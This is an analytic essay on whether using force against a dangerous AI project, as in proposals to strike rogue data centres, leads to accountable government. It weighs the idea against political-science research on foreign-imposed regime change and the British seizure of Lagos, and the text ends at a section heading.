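# Does using force to stop a harmful AI actor lead to accountable government afterwards?

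## The question, and how it can be tested

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that governments should be ready to use force against an AI project that endangers everyone else. The argument is recent, but states have long blockaded, bombed and invaded one another with the stated aim of ending slavery, mass killing or a weapons programme. Political scientists have studied the governments that followed.

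Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made one of the best-known proposals in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He called for a worldwide end to large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable models, and for a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years. The ceiling would bind governments and militaries as well as companies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The states that carried out the strike would then own the largest remaining clusters, and they would have shown that they attack anyone who builds a rival one. The plan works only if these states keep to the ceiling themselves, so somebody must be able to enforce it against them.

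Attacks on data centres have already happened, though for reasons other than stopping harmful AI. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Policy analysts in Washington have also begun to discuss using force against AI projects themselves. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing human-level AI.

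### Two claims

The case for using force to stop a harmful AI actor usually includes two claims: that force is needed to stop a given harm (the necessity claim), and that accountable government will follow (the aftermath claim). Advocates tend to argue for the necessity claim at length and assume the aftermath claim, perhaps because the harm looks so large that whatever comes later seems minor.

The necessity claim and the aftermath claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a company is a week from releasing a system that would help anyone build a plague, it refuses to stop, and no court can act in time. Soldiers seize the servers and prevent the harm, but their general then keeps the system and uses it to escape parliament's control. In that case only the necessity claim is true. Now suppose a government raids a project that was never dangerous, admits the mistake, compensates the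 owners and loses the next election over it. Only the aftermath claim is true here, because the raid was unjustified but the people who ordered it answered for it.

Real arguments for war have mixed the two claims. The political scientists Downes and Monten recall in a policy brief that American leaders defended the invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 partly by arguing that new democracies there would set off a wave of democratisation in the region. That claim was about the aftermath, so no discovery about Iraqi weapons could have confirmed or refuted it.

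Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, leaders might defend bombing a data centre by arguing that one actor's gamble with the world is the graver danger. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the scheme's proponents expect it to produce a stability like that between nuclear powers. Such a balance of threats might well prevent a war, but it would not amount to accountable government, because the people living under it could not vote it out or take it to court.

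### Terms

Coercive intervention means using or threatening military force, sabotage, arrest or seizure to make an actor stop what it is doing. The intervener is the party that uses force. The target may be a state, a company or an AI system. The term covers both a naval blockade and a police raid on a server room, and it applies whether or not the act was lawful or wise.

A government is accountable if others can question its rulers, courts or law can restrain them, and the governed can remove them without violence. This is narrower than good government, because a dictator may rule competently and even kindly, but his subjects have no remedy if he stops. Fair elections alone are not enough, because a fairly elected president who ignores the courts has escaped one of the three controls.

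In foreign-imposed regime change, one state openly or covertly removes another state's ruler or political system. The intervening state may only replace the leader, or it may also rebuild the country's institutions. Most of the statistical evidence concerns these operations, which only loosely resemble the AI proposals. An air strike that destroys a data centre, for example, leaves the government that built it in office. The claim about the aftermath then has to be about the intervener and how the surviving government behaves.

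The last distinction is between pre-emptive and preventive strikes. A pre-emptive strike is aimed at an attack that is about to begin, and a preventive strike at a threat expected later. *The War of Fog*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the debate over the Bush administration's policy, gives the standard examples. Israel's 1967 strike on Arab forces already drawn up for battle was pre-emptive, while Japan's 1941 attack on an America that was not yet a threat to it was preventive. The article cites the Congressional Research Service's view that international law has room for pre-emption against a clear and imminent threat. The legal case for prevention is much weaker, although Bush officials doubted that the distinction still made sense.

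Most proposals to strike AI projects are preventive. The feared system does not exist yet, and its builders may not intend to harm anyone. Critics can object that the intervener should wait for better evidence. Supporters answer that an AI far more capable than its makers might leave no time between the first clear evidence and the catastrophe, so an intervener who waited until the threat was imminent would act too late. Whether there would be time to act is an empirical question about AI that cannot be settled by studying past wars.

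### Four questions for every case

To test whether the stated harm was real, we compare what the intervener said before acting with what investigators learned later. The answer is "no" if the claim was either an honest mistake or a pretext, though the two reflect very differently on the people who made the decision.

One test is whether force ended the harm or only paused it or moved it elsewhere. A slave trade may shift to the next port along the coast, and a weapons programme may go underground and speed up. A quick military victory is therefore weak evidence that the harm has ended, and conditions ten years later are better evidence.

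The test is who ruled next and who could remove them. In a notice of Alexander Downes's book *Catastrophic Success*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes removing the governments of Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya as easy and replacing them as hard. According to a Belfer Center summary of research on regime change, leaders who owe their position to a foreign power often lack broad support at home and come to depend on their patron, and many are unwilling to risk office in a free election. The patron may be able to bring down such a ruler by withdrawing its troops or money, even when the people he governs cannot remove him.

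Whether government is accountable afterwards also depends on what happens to the intervener's own powers. A government that goes to war may acquire emergency authority, secret budgets, foreign bases or a precedent for the next operation, and some of these outlast the danger. Research on regime change has mostly measured effects on the target, not on the intervener. This gap matters more for AI, because an intervener that seizes a powerful system instead of destroying it then controls something it had called too dangerous for anyone to hold.

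### Scoring governments

Most of the numbers political scientists use to compare governments across countries and decades come from two datasets. Polity scores each state from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), based on how the chief executive gains office, what limits the executive's power and how open political participation is. Researchers commonly treat a state that scores +6 or above as a democracy. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) asks thousands of country experts detailed questions and combines their answers statistically into indices from 0 to 1, with margins of uncertainty.

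Polity and V-Dem measure something close to accountable government. The closest measures are Polity's score for limits on the executive and V-Dem's indices of judicial and legislative constraint. Polity gives a special code instead of an ordinary score to years in which foreign occupation has displaced a country's own government, so researchers have to drop some of the most interesting years or decide separately how to treat them. Both datasets also rate only countries, but several AI proposals would give power to companies or to an international body with authority to police data centres.

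### Why cause is hard to establish

Interveners choose their targets, so outcomes reflect that choice as well as the effect of force. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it can be large. In an invented example, 10% of poor, divided countries and 40% of rich, cohesive ones become accountable within a decade, whether or not they are invaded. If foreign powers invaded only poor, divided countries and a researcher compared these with the rich, cohesive ones, invasion would seem to lower the chance of accountable government by 30 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

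Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied seventy foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. They criticise earlier research for ignoring such effects, defining intervention too broadly, and focusing on what interveners did while neglecting conditions in the target country. They conclude that those conditions matter a great deal. They also expect future operations to take place mainly in poor and diverse countries, as in the example above.

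The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. Interveners avoid opponents who can retaliate severely, and no state has yet invaded a nuclear power to replace its government. The record therefore consists largely of stronger states acting against weaker ones, so a favourable result would be weak evidence about a strike on China or the United States.

Even with perfect data on targets, nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. Historians have to estimate how West Germany would have developed after 1945 without the Allied occupation, using other countries or prewar trends. Preventive strikes make the estimate harder because no catastrophe happens if the strike works or if the danger was imaginary. An intervener can claim success in both situations, and only captured documents, inspections or the testimony of insiders can show which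 one occurred.

The historical cases that follow, from Lagos in 1851 to Venezuela and Iran in 2026, differ in the harm, the method and the length of the foreign presence. A single well-documented case can disprove the claim that force always or never leads to accountable government, and its details can show how the outcome came about. The cases are not a representative sample of interventions, so the share with good outcomes cannot be used to estimate how often force succeeds.

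### A decision rule

Uncertainty about the aftermath is not enough to decide whether to use force. Doing nothing also has victims, and a person may reasonably accept a worse government to avoid a catastrophe. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) similarly examines the conditions under which pre-emptive or preventive attack in general is worth considering.

A simple calculation brings the two claims together. Let p0 be the chance of catastrophe without force and p1 the chance with it, and let H be the cost of the catastrophe. Let q0 and q1 be the chances of unaccountable rule without and with force, whether in the target or in the intervener's own country, and let G be its cost. C is the direct cost of the operation, including deaths, damage and the expected cost of retaliation. The expected loss without force is then

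p0H + q0G

and with force it is

p1H + q1G + C.

Force is worth using if the second sum is smaller than the first. Rearranged, the condition is

(p0 − p1)H > (q1 − q0)G + C.

The left side is the average catastrophic harm that force prevents. The right side is the added risk of unaccountable rule plus the direct losses from using force. The necessity claim is about p0 and p1, and the aftermath claim is about q1.

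Here is the rule with invented numbers. Suppose force cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and H is 1000 in some common unit of harm. The left side is 0.04 × 1000 = 40. Suppose force also raises the chance of unaccountable rule from 20% to 60%, G is 50, and C is 10. The right side is 0.4 × 50 + 10 = 30. Since 40 exceeds 30, force is worth using, even though it makes unaccountable rule three times as likely.

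If force instead lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 9%, the left side falls to 0.01 × 1000 = 10 while the right side stays at 30, and force is no longer worth using. With these figures the break-even p1 is 7%, so the decision depends on a few percentage points that nobody knows how to measure.

The difference between 6% and 9% roughly corresponds to the difference between ending a danger and delaying it. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* traces the case for sabotage to the rule of thumb that a thing stops working if you blow it up, and grants that this holds for dams and bridges. It is less certain to hold for a data centre, because the engineers, the methods and any copies of the model held elsewhere would survive. The post also gives the counterargument that AI infrastructure is expensive, exposed and slow to replace, so the delay could be long. A long delay is useful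 if governments use it to reach an agreement or researchers use it to make the systems safer. Otherwise, most of the danger returns once the data centre is rebuilt. Force could even make p1 larger than p0, for example by driving the target to hide its work and hurry, which would make the left side negative.

The values of H and G are as contestable as the probabilities. Someone who sets H at a million because the catastrophe would be human extinction needs a reduction of only 0.003 percentage points to justify force, all else equal. No evidence could show that a strike had failed to achieve so small a reduction, so the rule no longer restrains anyone who accepts that value. An opponent of force can do the same with G. If advanced AI let an unaccountable ruler hold power permanently, the harm might approach that of the catastrophe. Setting G at 1000 in the first example raises the right side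 to 410, against a left side of 40.

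## What studies of imposed regime change have found

The decision rule depends on q1, the chance of unaccountable rule if somebody uses force. The closest estimates come from political scientists who study one use of force, the overthrow of foreign governments. They have listed such overthrows, in some cases since 1816, and compared the countries involved with countries that outsiders left alone. Most of the results are discouraging. Critics dispute which cases belong on the lists and whether the comparisons are fair, and some of their objections are strong.

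### Seventy overthrown governments

Much of the later argument depends on the dataset behind *Forced to Be Free?*, the 2013 article by Monten and Downes. It includes cases in which one state's government removes another state's effective leader by force or coercion and the target remains formally sovereign. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, reports that the full dataset has 107 cases. They range from 1821, when Austria forced revolutionaries out of power in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, to the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003. The main findings of *Forced to Be Free?* are based on the seventy twentieth-century cases.

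The article examines whether the targets became more democratic than similar countries, and whether they were more likely to become consolidated democracies, meaning ones stable enough to last. The comparison matters because some of the change might have happened without an invasion. For example, a state might move from −7 to −3 on the Polity scale in the decade after an invasion, a gain of four points. If similar states that nobody invaded moved from −7 to −4 over the same decade, only one point of the gain can be due to the invasion.

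On average, the real gains in democracy were small. In their 2013 policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten report that the targets were also no more likely than similar states to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

These averages combine very different operations. Those in which the intervener replaced the ruler but left the political system alone were the least likely to bring democracy. American-backed coups put Mohammad Reza Pahlavi in power in Iran in 1953 and Augusto Pinochet in Chile in 1973. Both men ruled as dictators and resisted giving up office by democratic means. Pahlavi and Carlos Castillo Armas, who took over Guatemala in 1954, both lost power by violence.

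In other operations the intervener also built institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections. The evidence on these operations is more hopeful but harder to interpret. Peceny notes that in a simple comparison, institution-building is associated with more democracy. The association also appears in a rare events logit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that seldom occur, which uses all 6,618 observations in the dataset. But most of those observations come from countries whose governments were not overthrown by a foreign power, and many of these countries have little in common with the ones that were targets.

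Downes and Monten therefore turned to matching. They compared each intervention with cases that had similar domestic conditions thought to affect democracy, and left out the rest. This was meant to address selection effects by comparing a poor and divided target with another poor and divided country. In the matched data, the link between institution-building and democracy was significant only at the .10 level. This means that if institution-building had no effect, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong up to one time in ten, whereas researchers usually require no more than one in twenty.

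Peceny agrees that the matched results deserve more weight than the stronger results from the full dataset. However, matching discards most of the observations, so a real but moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The result for institution-building is therefore inconclusive and does not show that institution-building has no effect.

Conditions in the target country made a clearer difference. Reforms were more likely to succeed where the country was economically developed, had few social and ethnic divisions, and had some experience of representative government. Without these conditions, reforms achieved little, even when the intervener made a serious effort. West Germany and Japan, the usual examples of success, were already industrialised and had little ethnic diversity when the occupations began.

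Wealth and social cohesion probably help because they give the losers of an election more reason to accept the result. A politician who loses in a rich and fairly cohesive country can expect to keep an income, stay safe and compete again in a few years. In a poor country, public office may be the only good source of income, and where parties follow sect or ethnicity, the same group may expect to lose every time. Downes and Monten point to Iraq, where fighting between Sunni and Shia communities hindered the compromises that power-sharing required. Earlier representative government also helps, because some people already know how to run a parliament or lead an opposition.

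Some apparent successes should carry little weight. The Allied victory in 1945 brought democratic government back to France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and a simple tally of regime changes would count all three as successes. Downes and Monten observe that outsiders restored democracy in these countries after a wartime interruption rather than creating it. These cases therefore provide little evidence about building accountable institutions where none existed before.

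Weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards, which the brief calls a paradox. A government that picks its targets by how easily its army can defeat them will therefore tend to pick the ones with the worst prospects for democracy.

### Which cases count

William Nomikos, another political scientist, challenged how Downes and Monten had classified their cases. According to the description of his replication data, he reclassified some of them as foreign-imposed democratisation and ran a new analysis of that category. Downes and Monten replied in the same exchange, *Correspondence* (Nomikos, Downes and Monten, 2013). Downes (2023) remains sceptical in *Catastrophic Success*, advising leaders to reserve regime change for the rare cases that meet a set of favourable preconditions.

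With so few cases, the dispute can change the answer. Suppose interveners tried to build democracy in twenty countries and succeeded in eight, a rate of 40%. A second researcher decides that in five of the failures the intervener staged an election but never meant the winner to govern. Excluding those five leaves eight successes in fifteen cases, so the rate rises to 53% even though the history is the same.

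Either researcher could be right about those five elections, but both know how each country turned out, which makes it easy to remember failed efforts as half-hearted and successful ones as sincere. A fair classification would rely on what the intervener spent, ordered and promised at the start.

Peceny, who had earlier written a book on promoting democracy by force, raises a different problem. The definition requires the removal of an incumbent leader, but outside powers have often used force to change a political system without removing one. The dataset therefore leaves out interventions that helped settle civil wars, such as the one that led to the Dayton Accords and ended the war in Bosnia. It also leaves out several countries that became consolidated democracies after United Nations peacekeeping missions. The Philippines during the Huk rebellion and El Salvador in the 1980s are missing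 too, although in Peceny's view American pressure on an allied government helped make elections more democratic in both. He thinks these omissions bias the results against intervention.

Other missing cases would lower the average or complicate it. The United States armed the Afghan mujahideen, who replaced one authoritarian regime with another several years after American support ended. It also backed UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola that lost its war. In Nicaragua, the American-funded contras helped push President Daniel Ortega into holding the 1990 election. He lost to a democratically elected successor, so his removal does not meet the dataset's definition of overthrow by a foreign power.

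Peceny guesses that the additions would roughly cancel out, though he says nobody can be sure. His objection matters most for the result on institution-building, which is so close to the usual threshold for statistical significance that a few more Balkan and Central American successes in the matched data might move it across.

In Bosnia, El Salvador and Nicaragua, the successes he omitted, outsiders used force or paid for it, but existing local parties bargained over a settlement or competed in an election. Some of those parties had armed supporters of their own. If such cases do turn out better on average, the reason may be the bargain among local parties more than the force that came before it.

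### Why an intervener may want a ruler who answers to few

Democratic interveners have a weak record of establishing democracy, though their leaders often promise it. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, look for an explanation in the target state's policies that matter most to the intervening leader's political survival. A president who sends troops abroad has to keep supporters at home, and those supporters may want the target to give up a weapon, expel a militant group or open a port. They are less likely to vote on whether the target's courts are independent.

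The argument belongs to a wider theory that Bueno de Mesquita developed with colleagues. In this theory, every ruler depends on a "winning coalition", the group whose support keeps him in office. A dictator's coalition may consist of generals, security chiefs and a few rich families, while an elected leader's includes a large part of the electorate. A ruler with a small coalition can keep it loyal with private rewards such as money, contracts and posts. When the coalition is large, each member's share of these rewards is too small to matter, so the ruler does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as roads or public safety.

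Suppose a foreign power pays a new ruler $500 million a year for his cooperation. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $500,000, which can buy a person's loyalty for years. If he needs 5 million voters, he can give each of them only $100, which they would hardly notice.

An unpopular concession costs a ruler less when he has fewer supporters to satisfy. Suppose the foreign power wants a military base in return for its $500 million, and each supporter would need $200 to accept it. The ruler with 1,000 supporters must spend 1,000 × $200 = $200,000 and keeps almost all of the $500 million. The ruler with 5 million must spend 5,000,000 × $200 = $1 billion, twice what the foreign power is paying, so he will either refuse or agree and lose the next election.

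Members of a small coalition also have reason to stay loyal if the ruler can choose from a large pool of replacements. A general who defects gives up $500,000 a year and may not find a place in the next ruler's circle. An intervener that wants a policy to last may value this stability. On this account, a democratic government can sincerely prefer democracy in general and still choose a friendly dictator in a particular country, because free elections there might bring its opponents to power.

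The theory fits the finding that democratic interveners produce no more democracy than authoritarian ones. It fits less well with Peceny's observation that various democracies in the Downes and Monten dataset made significant efforts to promote democratic institutions, which leaders interested only in compliance would have had little reason to do.

The arithmetic also depends on the $200 cost per voter. If the target's citizens want what the intervener wants, that cost falls to zero, and an elected ruler can comply without paying it. This might be the case with an AI project that frightened the people living near it. If they instead saw the project as a national achievement or as protection against a rival, an intervener who wanted it to stay closed would have a motive to keep them out of the decision.

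### Civil war

People cannot hold a government to account while armed groups fight over who governs. In a 2011 essay excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes reported that more than 40% of states that underwent foreign-imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. This figure is not adjusted for the fact that some of these countries would have had a civil war anyway. In others, the violence was part of the overthrow itself. After a Romanian invasion unseated Béla Kun's Communist regime in Hungary in 1919, his successor Miklós Horthy carried out a "White Terror" against supposed Communists that killed roughly 5,000 people.

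Peic and Reiter's *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* estimates the effect of regime change itself by comparing countries year by year, again with a rare events logit. They treated a country as exposed for five years after an imposed change and controlled for other known influences on civil war, including economic development, democracy and ethnic division. Their explanation centres on infrastructural power, a state's ability to collect taxes, police its territory and carry out decisions far from the capital. A war between states can destroy that ability. If the intervener then replaces the political institutions as well as the leader, the country also loses the officials and procedures that might have kept order.

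The results largely match this explanation. Peic and Reiter found that imposed regime change almost never caused a civil war unless it involved both a war between states and a change of institutions, and even the two together did not always cause one. In their data, no civil war began after a foreign power installed a democracy without first fighting a war against the target.

When Peic and Reiter repeated the analysis with another research team's measure of imposed institutional change, they found no significant relation between that measure and civil war. The finding about institutions therefore depends partly on whose definition of institutional change is used. They also could not confirm that the presence of occupation troops makes civil war more likely. In a further test, they added fifteen countries that foreign armies had occupied in the 1930s and 1940s, most of them under German or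 Soviet control. A civil war began in only one, Yugoslavia in 1942. Harsh occupiers can evidently prevent civil war, at least for a time, without establishing an accountable government.

Downes, who studies a longer period, also finds that regime change raises the risk of civil war. His data cover 120 imposed regime changes between 1816 and 2008, according to the political scientist James Lee Ray's review of the book for PRIO. Downes proposes two mechanisms. The first is that an overthrow sometimes causes the defeated army to disintegrate, and thousands of men leave for the countryside with their weapons. They have lost their pay and position and may fear punishment by the new government, which has too few reliable troops to disarm them. Many then join an insurgency against the intervener, which must stay and fight or leave a weak government to face the insurgents alone. Iraq after 2003 is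 the best-known recent example.

An intervener can try to lower the risk of civil war by keeping the old army together, but this can leave the least accountable part of the old regime in place. The new rulers then depend on officers who served their predecessors and who may be able to block attempts to put the army under civilian control.

The two sets of findings disagree about operations that replace only the leader. Peic and Reiter find that new institutions are part of what makes regime change dangerous, so replacing only the leader should carry less risk of civil war. According to Ray, Downes finds that leader-only changes are particularly likely to end badly, especially when the army falls apart or the new ruler's foreign and domestic supporters want different things. The findings may differ partly because Downes also studies bad outcomes besides civil war, including the violent removal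 of the new ruler and conflict with the intervener. The periods studied also begin more than a century apart. For an intervener who hopes to remove one dangerous person and change nothing else, Peic and Reiter's findings are somewhat reassuring about civil war. But Downes and Monten found in earlier work that such operations were the least likely to bring democracy.

### One ruler, two masters

Downes's second mechanism is the conflicting demands on a ruler installed by a foreign government. That government expects something in return for putting him in power, but the people he governs did not choose him and usually want something else. If he does what the foreign government asks, he looks like its servant, and his opponents at home gain support for a revolt or a coup. If he sides with his own people, he angers the foreign government, which may cut off his money or try to replace him as well.

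This helps to explain why Downes finds that regime change makes the violent removal of leaders in the target state more likely. That finding counts directly against the aftermath claim, because accountable government requires that people can remove a ruler without violence, such as through elections or courts.

Rwanda's relations with the Democratic Republic of the Congo show how the mechanism works. Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko and become president in 1997. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan officers around Kabila, and in the summer of 1998 he ordered them out of the country. Within days Rwanda was supporting a rebellion against him. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) uses the Congo wars as its case study of why imposed rulers disappoint the governments that impose them.

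This conflicts with part of the theory about compliant rulers. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs explain why an intervener would want a ruler who answers to few people, but Downes and O'Rourke doubt that the intervener gets what it wanted. They argue that a state's interests abroad rarely come down to one person's preferences. The new ruler faces the same neighbours, generals and disputed borders as the old one. A Cato Institute paper makes a similar argument about American policy and adds that overuse of regime change makes other foreign policy tools less effective.

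### Do the new rulers comply?

To test this, Downes and O'Rourke used data on pairs of states between 1816 and 2000 to measure how often the intervener and its target later came into conflict. They counted militarised interstate disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to minor clashes and full wars. According to Hashimoto's summary of the results in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (2017), regime changes that installed only a new leader led to more disputes over the following five or ten years. Those that also installed new institutions, democratic or otherwise, made no clear difference. Covert regime changes of every type led to more disputes.

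Only the restoration of a former leader led to fewer. France, for example, put deposed leaders back in office in Gabon in 1964 and in the Comoros in 1995. Downes and O'Rourke suggest that people are less likely to see such leaders as tools of a foreign power. Hashimoto doubts this, arguing that a restored ruler also depends on a patron and that whatever brought him down the first time may still be there.

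Downes and O'Rourke also expect relations to improve when an authoritarian intervener successfully imposes repressive institutions, as the Soviet Union did in its sphere of interest during the Cold War. Repression protects the imposed ruler from his own people, so he can keep obeying his patron. In their account, successful democratisation can also bring peace, but in a different way. Peaceful relations between intervener and target are therefore poor evidence of accountable government, because a well-armed dictatorship can also produce them.

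The dataset lists 57 covert attempts at regime change, of which 25 succeeded. It contains 95 successful overt operations but no failed ones, because Downes and O'Rourke presumed that there were too many to collect. Hashimoto objects that this distorts the variable the whole analysis depends on, because a country that fought off an invader enters the data as if no one had tried to overthrow its government.

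In *Reconsidering the Outcomes of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change* (2018), Ruolin Su reopened the question of how these interventions turn out, and Downes and O'Rourke replied. Hashimoto's review covers method in more detail. He has a stake in the question, because he published a 2008 study with Nigel Lo and Dan Reiter that found regime change after a war greatly prolonged the peace between the former enemies. That study covered only states that had just fought each other. This makes the cases more alike, but the study is little guide to what happens when a state overthrows a government with which it was at peace.

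Hashimoto calls many of the findings fragile and the effects small. Where regime change appears to cause more conflict, it adds between half a percentage point and two points of risk a year. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that there is virtually no effect, but that may understate the risk over a longer period. If two states would otherwise almost never clash, an extra two points a year adds up to about an 18% chance of at least one dispute over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18), and an extra half a point adds up to about 5%. An intervener might accept either risk, but the larger one is hard to call negligible. Even so, an intervener who used force to improve relations would have achieved little.

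His deeper objection is that regime change may not cause the later conflict, because states that overthrow each other's governments are already enemies and would probably clash again anyway. Downes and O'Rourke try to control for this, but their variables predict conflict poorly. No dataset records how determined a president was, or what his advisers believed about the enemy. Matching has the same weakness, because researchers can match only on what they have measured. This also applies to Downes and Monten's results on democracy.

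Adding more control variables can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose regime change weakens the police, and weak police allow a civil war to start. A researcher who controls for the strength of the police compares only countries whose police are equally weak, so the result leaves out the harm that regime change did by weakening them. Ray criticizes Downes's book on these grounds, and would have left out any variable that regime change itself can alter. In this example the mistake makes regime change look safer than it is, but in other cases it can make regime change look more dangerous.

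The critics have weakened the claim that regime change reliably worsens relations, but they have not produced comparable evidence that it reliably makes governments accountable. Peceny, who is more sympathetic to such efforts than Downes, still accepts that the record made the attempts in Iraq and Afghanistan look ill-advised.

### From an average to a single case

A government deciding whether to intervene faces one country, and the average may describe that country poorly. In the invented figures below, the intervener either builds institutions after overthrowing a government or does not.

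| Target country | Chance of accountable government without institution-building | Chance with institution-building |
|---|---|---|
| Poor and divided | 5% | 6% |
| Rich and cohesive | 20% | 55% |

If eight targets in ten are poor and divided, institution-building raises the average chance by about eight points, from 8% to 15.8%. The gain is one point in the poor countries and 35 points in the rich ones, so a planner who relied on the average would expect far too much in a poor country and too little in a rich one.

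A researcher could study only past cases that resemble the present one, but few would remain. Out of about a hundred operations, perhaps five took place in fairly rich countries, had elections sponsored by the intervener, and left the old army together. If three of those five ended well, the success rate would be 60%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether the next operation is more likely to succeed or fail.

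The averages are more useful as a starting point. Accountable government is an unusual result after an overthrow, so anyone who predicts it should be able to explain what makes this target different. Based on the two mechanisms, officials should ask whether the army will stay together and who will command it, and whether the proposed ruler has supporters of his own and they want what the intervener wants. Officials can look for answers before they act, although in a closed dictatorship they may not find good ones. The datasets stop between 2000 and 2008, so officials cannot learn much from the most recent operations.

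The difficulty is greater for AI because the datasets contain almost no attacks on laboratories or companies, since their definition excludes them. The Downes and Monten list includes a case only if a foreign government removes a state's effective leader. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor does not qualify because Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 22 years. Sabotage of a data centre would not qualify either, nor would a police raid on a software company, which need not involve a foreign government.

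The studies also do not track accountability within the intervening country. Research on states of emergency is more relevant here because it examines what governments do with exceptional powers at home.

The countries also differ. A state that can build the most advanced AI is likely to be rich, and Downes and Monten found that wealth improves the prospects of democratic reform. But wealth also pays for armed forces that make other states unlikely to attempt an overthrow. The leading AI powers are therefore unlikely to meet all the conditions that would favour a good aftermath, which are wealth, cohesion and full foreign control.

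Some of the reasoning in these studies may apply to AI actors even if the numbers do not. If an air strike leaves an army intact, there is no reason to expect the kind of insurgency that follows an army's collapse. The problem of serving two masters could arise wherever an outsider chooses the person in charge. If a government seized an AI company and installed a manager, the manager would owe the job to that government but would also need engineers who might resign rather than work for the government. The more the manager relied on the government to keep the engineers there, the less anyone inside the company could object to what the government wanted done with the AI system.

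## Lagos, the Congo and Cambodia: force against slavery and mass killing

An intervention against an undeniable evil might turn out better than the statistical averages suggest. Britain attacked Lagos over the slave trade, King Leopold II of Belgium presented his conquest of the Congo as a war on slave raiders, and Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge while they were killing Cambodians on a vast scale. These harms were clearly real, which leaves three of the four questions: whether force ended the harm, who ruled next and who could remove them, and what happened to the intervener's own powers.

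### Lagos, 1851 to 1861

Lagos began as an island kingdom on the coast of what is now Nigeria. By the 1790s it was the busiest slave port in the Bight of Benin, according to the University of Stirling (2025). Around 250,000 enslaved people left it between 1765 and 1851, more of them for Brazil than anywhere else.

In 1845 the king of Lagos, Akitoye, lost his throne to his nephew Kosoko, who worked with Portuguese and Brazilian slave dealers. Akitoye asked the British for help and promised to give up the slave trade. Smith (1978), in *The Lagos Consulate 1851-1861*, finds no evidence that Akitoye had opposed the trade while he was king. A well-known slaver, Domingo Martinez, had backed his earlier attempts to retake Lagos. Anglican missionaries nevertheless presented him to London as an enemy of slavery.

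In November 1851 the British consul, John Beecroft, asked Kosoko to sign a treaty against exporting slaves, and Kosoko refused. Five days later a force of 306 men attacked Lagos and had to withdraw. A larger force came at Christmas and bombarded the town with guns and rockets until Kosoko fled. Fifteen of the attackers died, and nobody recorded how many Lagosians were killed. A trader who arrived in February described a ruined town with 5,000 or 6,000 people left out of some 22,000, though Smith warns that the trader's memoirs are often inaccurate.

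The British navy put Akitoye back on the throne, and on 1 January 1852 he signed a treaty aboard a British warship. He promised to end the export of slaves, expel the dealers, protect missionaries and give no other country's traders better terms than Britain's. If the slave trade resumed, Britain could stop it by force. The treaty did not restrict slavery within the kingdom, and it gave the people of Lagos no way to question or remove their king.

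Slave exports from Lagos ended, but some of the dealers moved to Porto Novo, about fifty miles west, or joined Kosoko at Epe, about thirty miles east. Kosoko renounced the export trade in 1854 in return for an allowance and British recognition of his own port. In August 1861 a British naval officer was still complaining of new slave shipments from elsewhere in the Bight. Slavery inside Lagos lasted for the rest of the century. Britain had promoted palm oil as a lawful substitute for the slave trade, but Smith notes that the success of palm oil encouraged slave trading inland.

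In 1851 the Admiralty ordered its commander not to keep possession of Lagos or stay longer than necessary. But Akitoye was weak, Kosoko was close by, and a British consul soon settled in the town. In July 1861 a Foreign Office official wrote that the consul had been the town's real ruler for some years. The British government had decided in June to annex Lagos, partly because it feared that France would take it first.

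Akitoye's son Dosunmu was now king. The acting consul, William McCoskry, and a naval commander, Norman Bedingfeld, put the plan to him on 30 July. When he hesitated, they told him that they would take the island on 6 August whatever he answered. Dosunmu signed, but later complained to Queen Victoria that they had brought armed marines and threatened to open fire. Bedingfeld said the marines had stood outside the palace, close by in case they were needed.

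The stated purposes of the *Treaty with Lagos, 1861* were to protect the inhabitants, end the slave trade and prevent wars fought to capture slaves. Dosunmu gave up "full, and absolute dominion and sovereignty". He kept the title of king, received a pension and could still settle disputes among Lagosians if they agreed, subject to appeal to British laws. The British government disregarded the protests he and his chiefs sent to London.

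The attack on Lagos also became a model for others. In April 1861 another consul, Henry Foote, set Porto Novo on fire with rockets and, by his own estimate, killed about 500 of its defenders while losing one man. He boasted that he had done much better than the attackers of Lagos. The foreign secretary wrote that Whydah, a slave port further west, should be attacked in the same way unless its rulers gave it up.

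British officials did answer to the foreign secretary and to Parliament, but Lagosians had no vote for Parliament. After the failed attack of November 1851, a new foreign secretary told Beecroft that he had exceeded his instructions, but praised his zeal in the same dispatch. In 1865 a parliamentary committee recommended retreat rather than expansion in West Africa, but Lagos stayed under British rule until Nigeria became independent in 1960.

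### Why Britain did it

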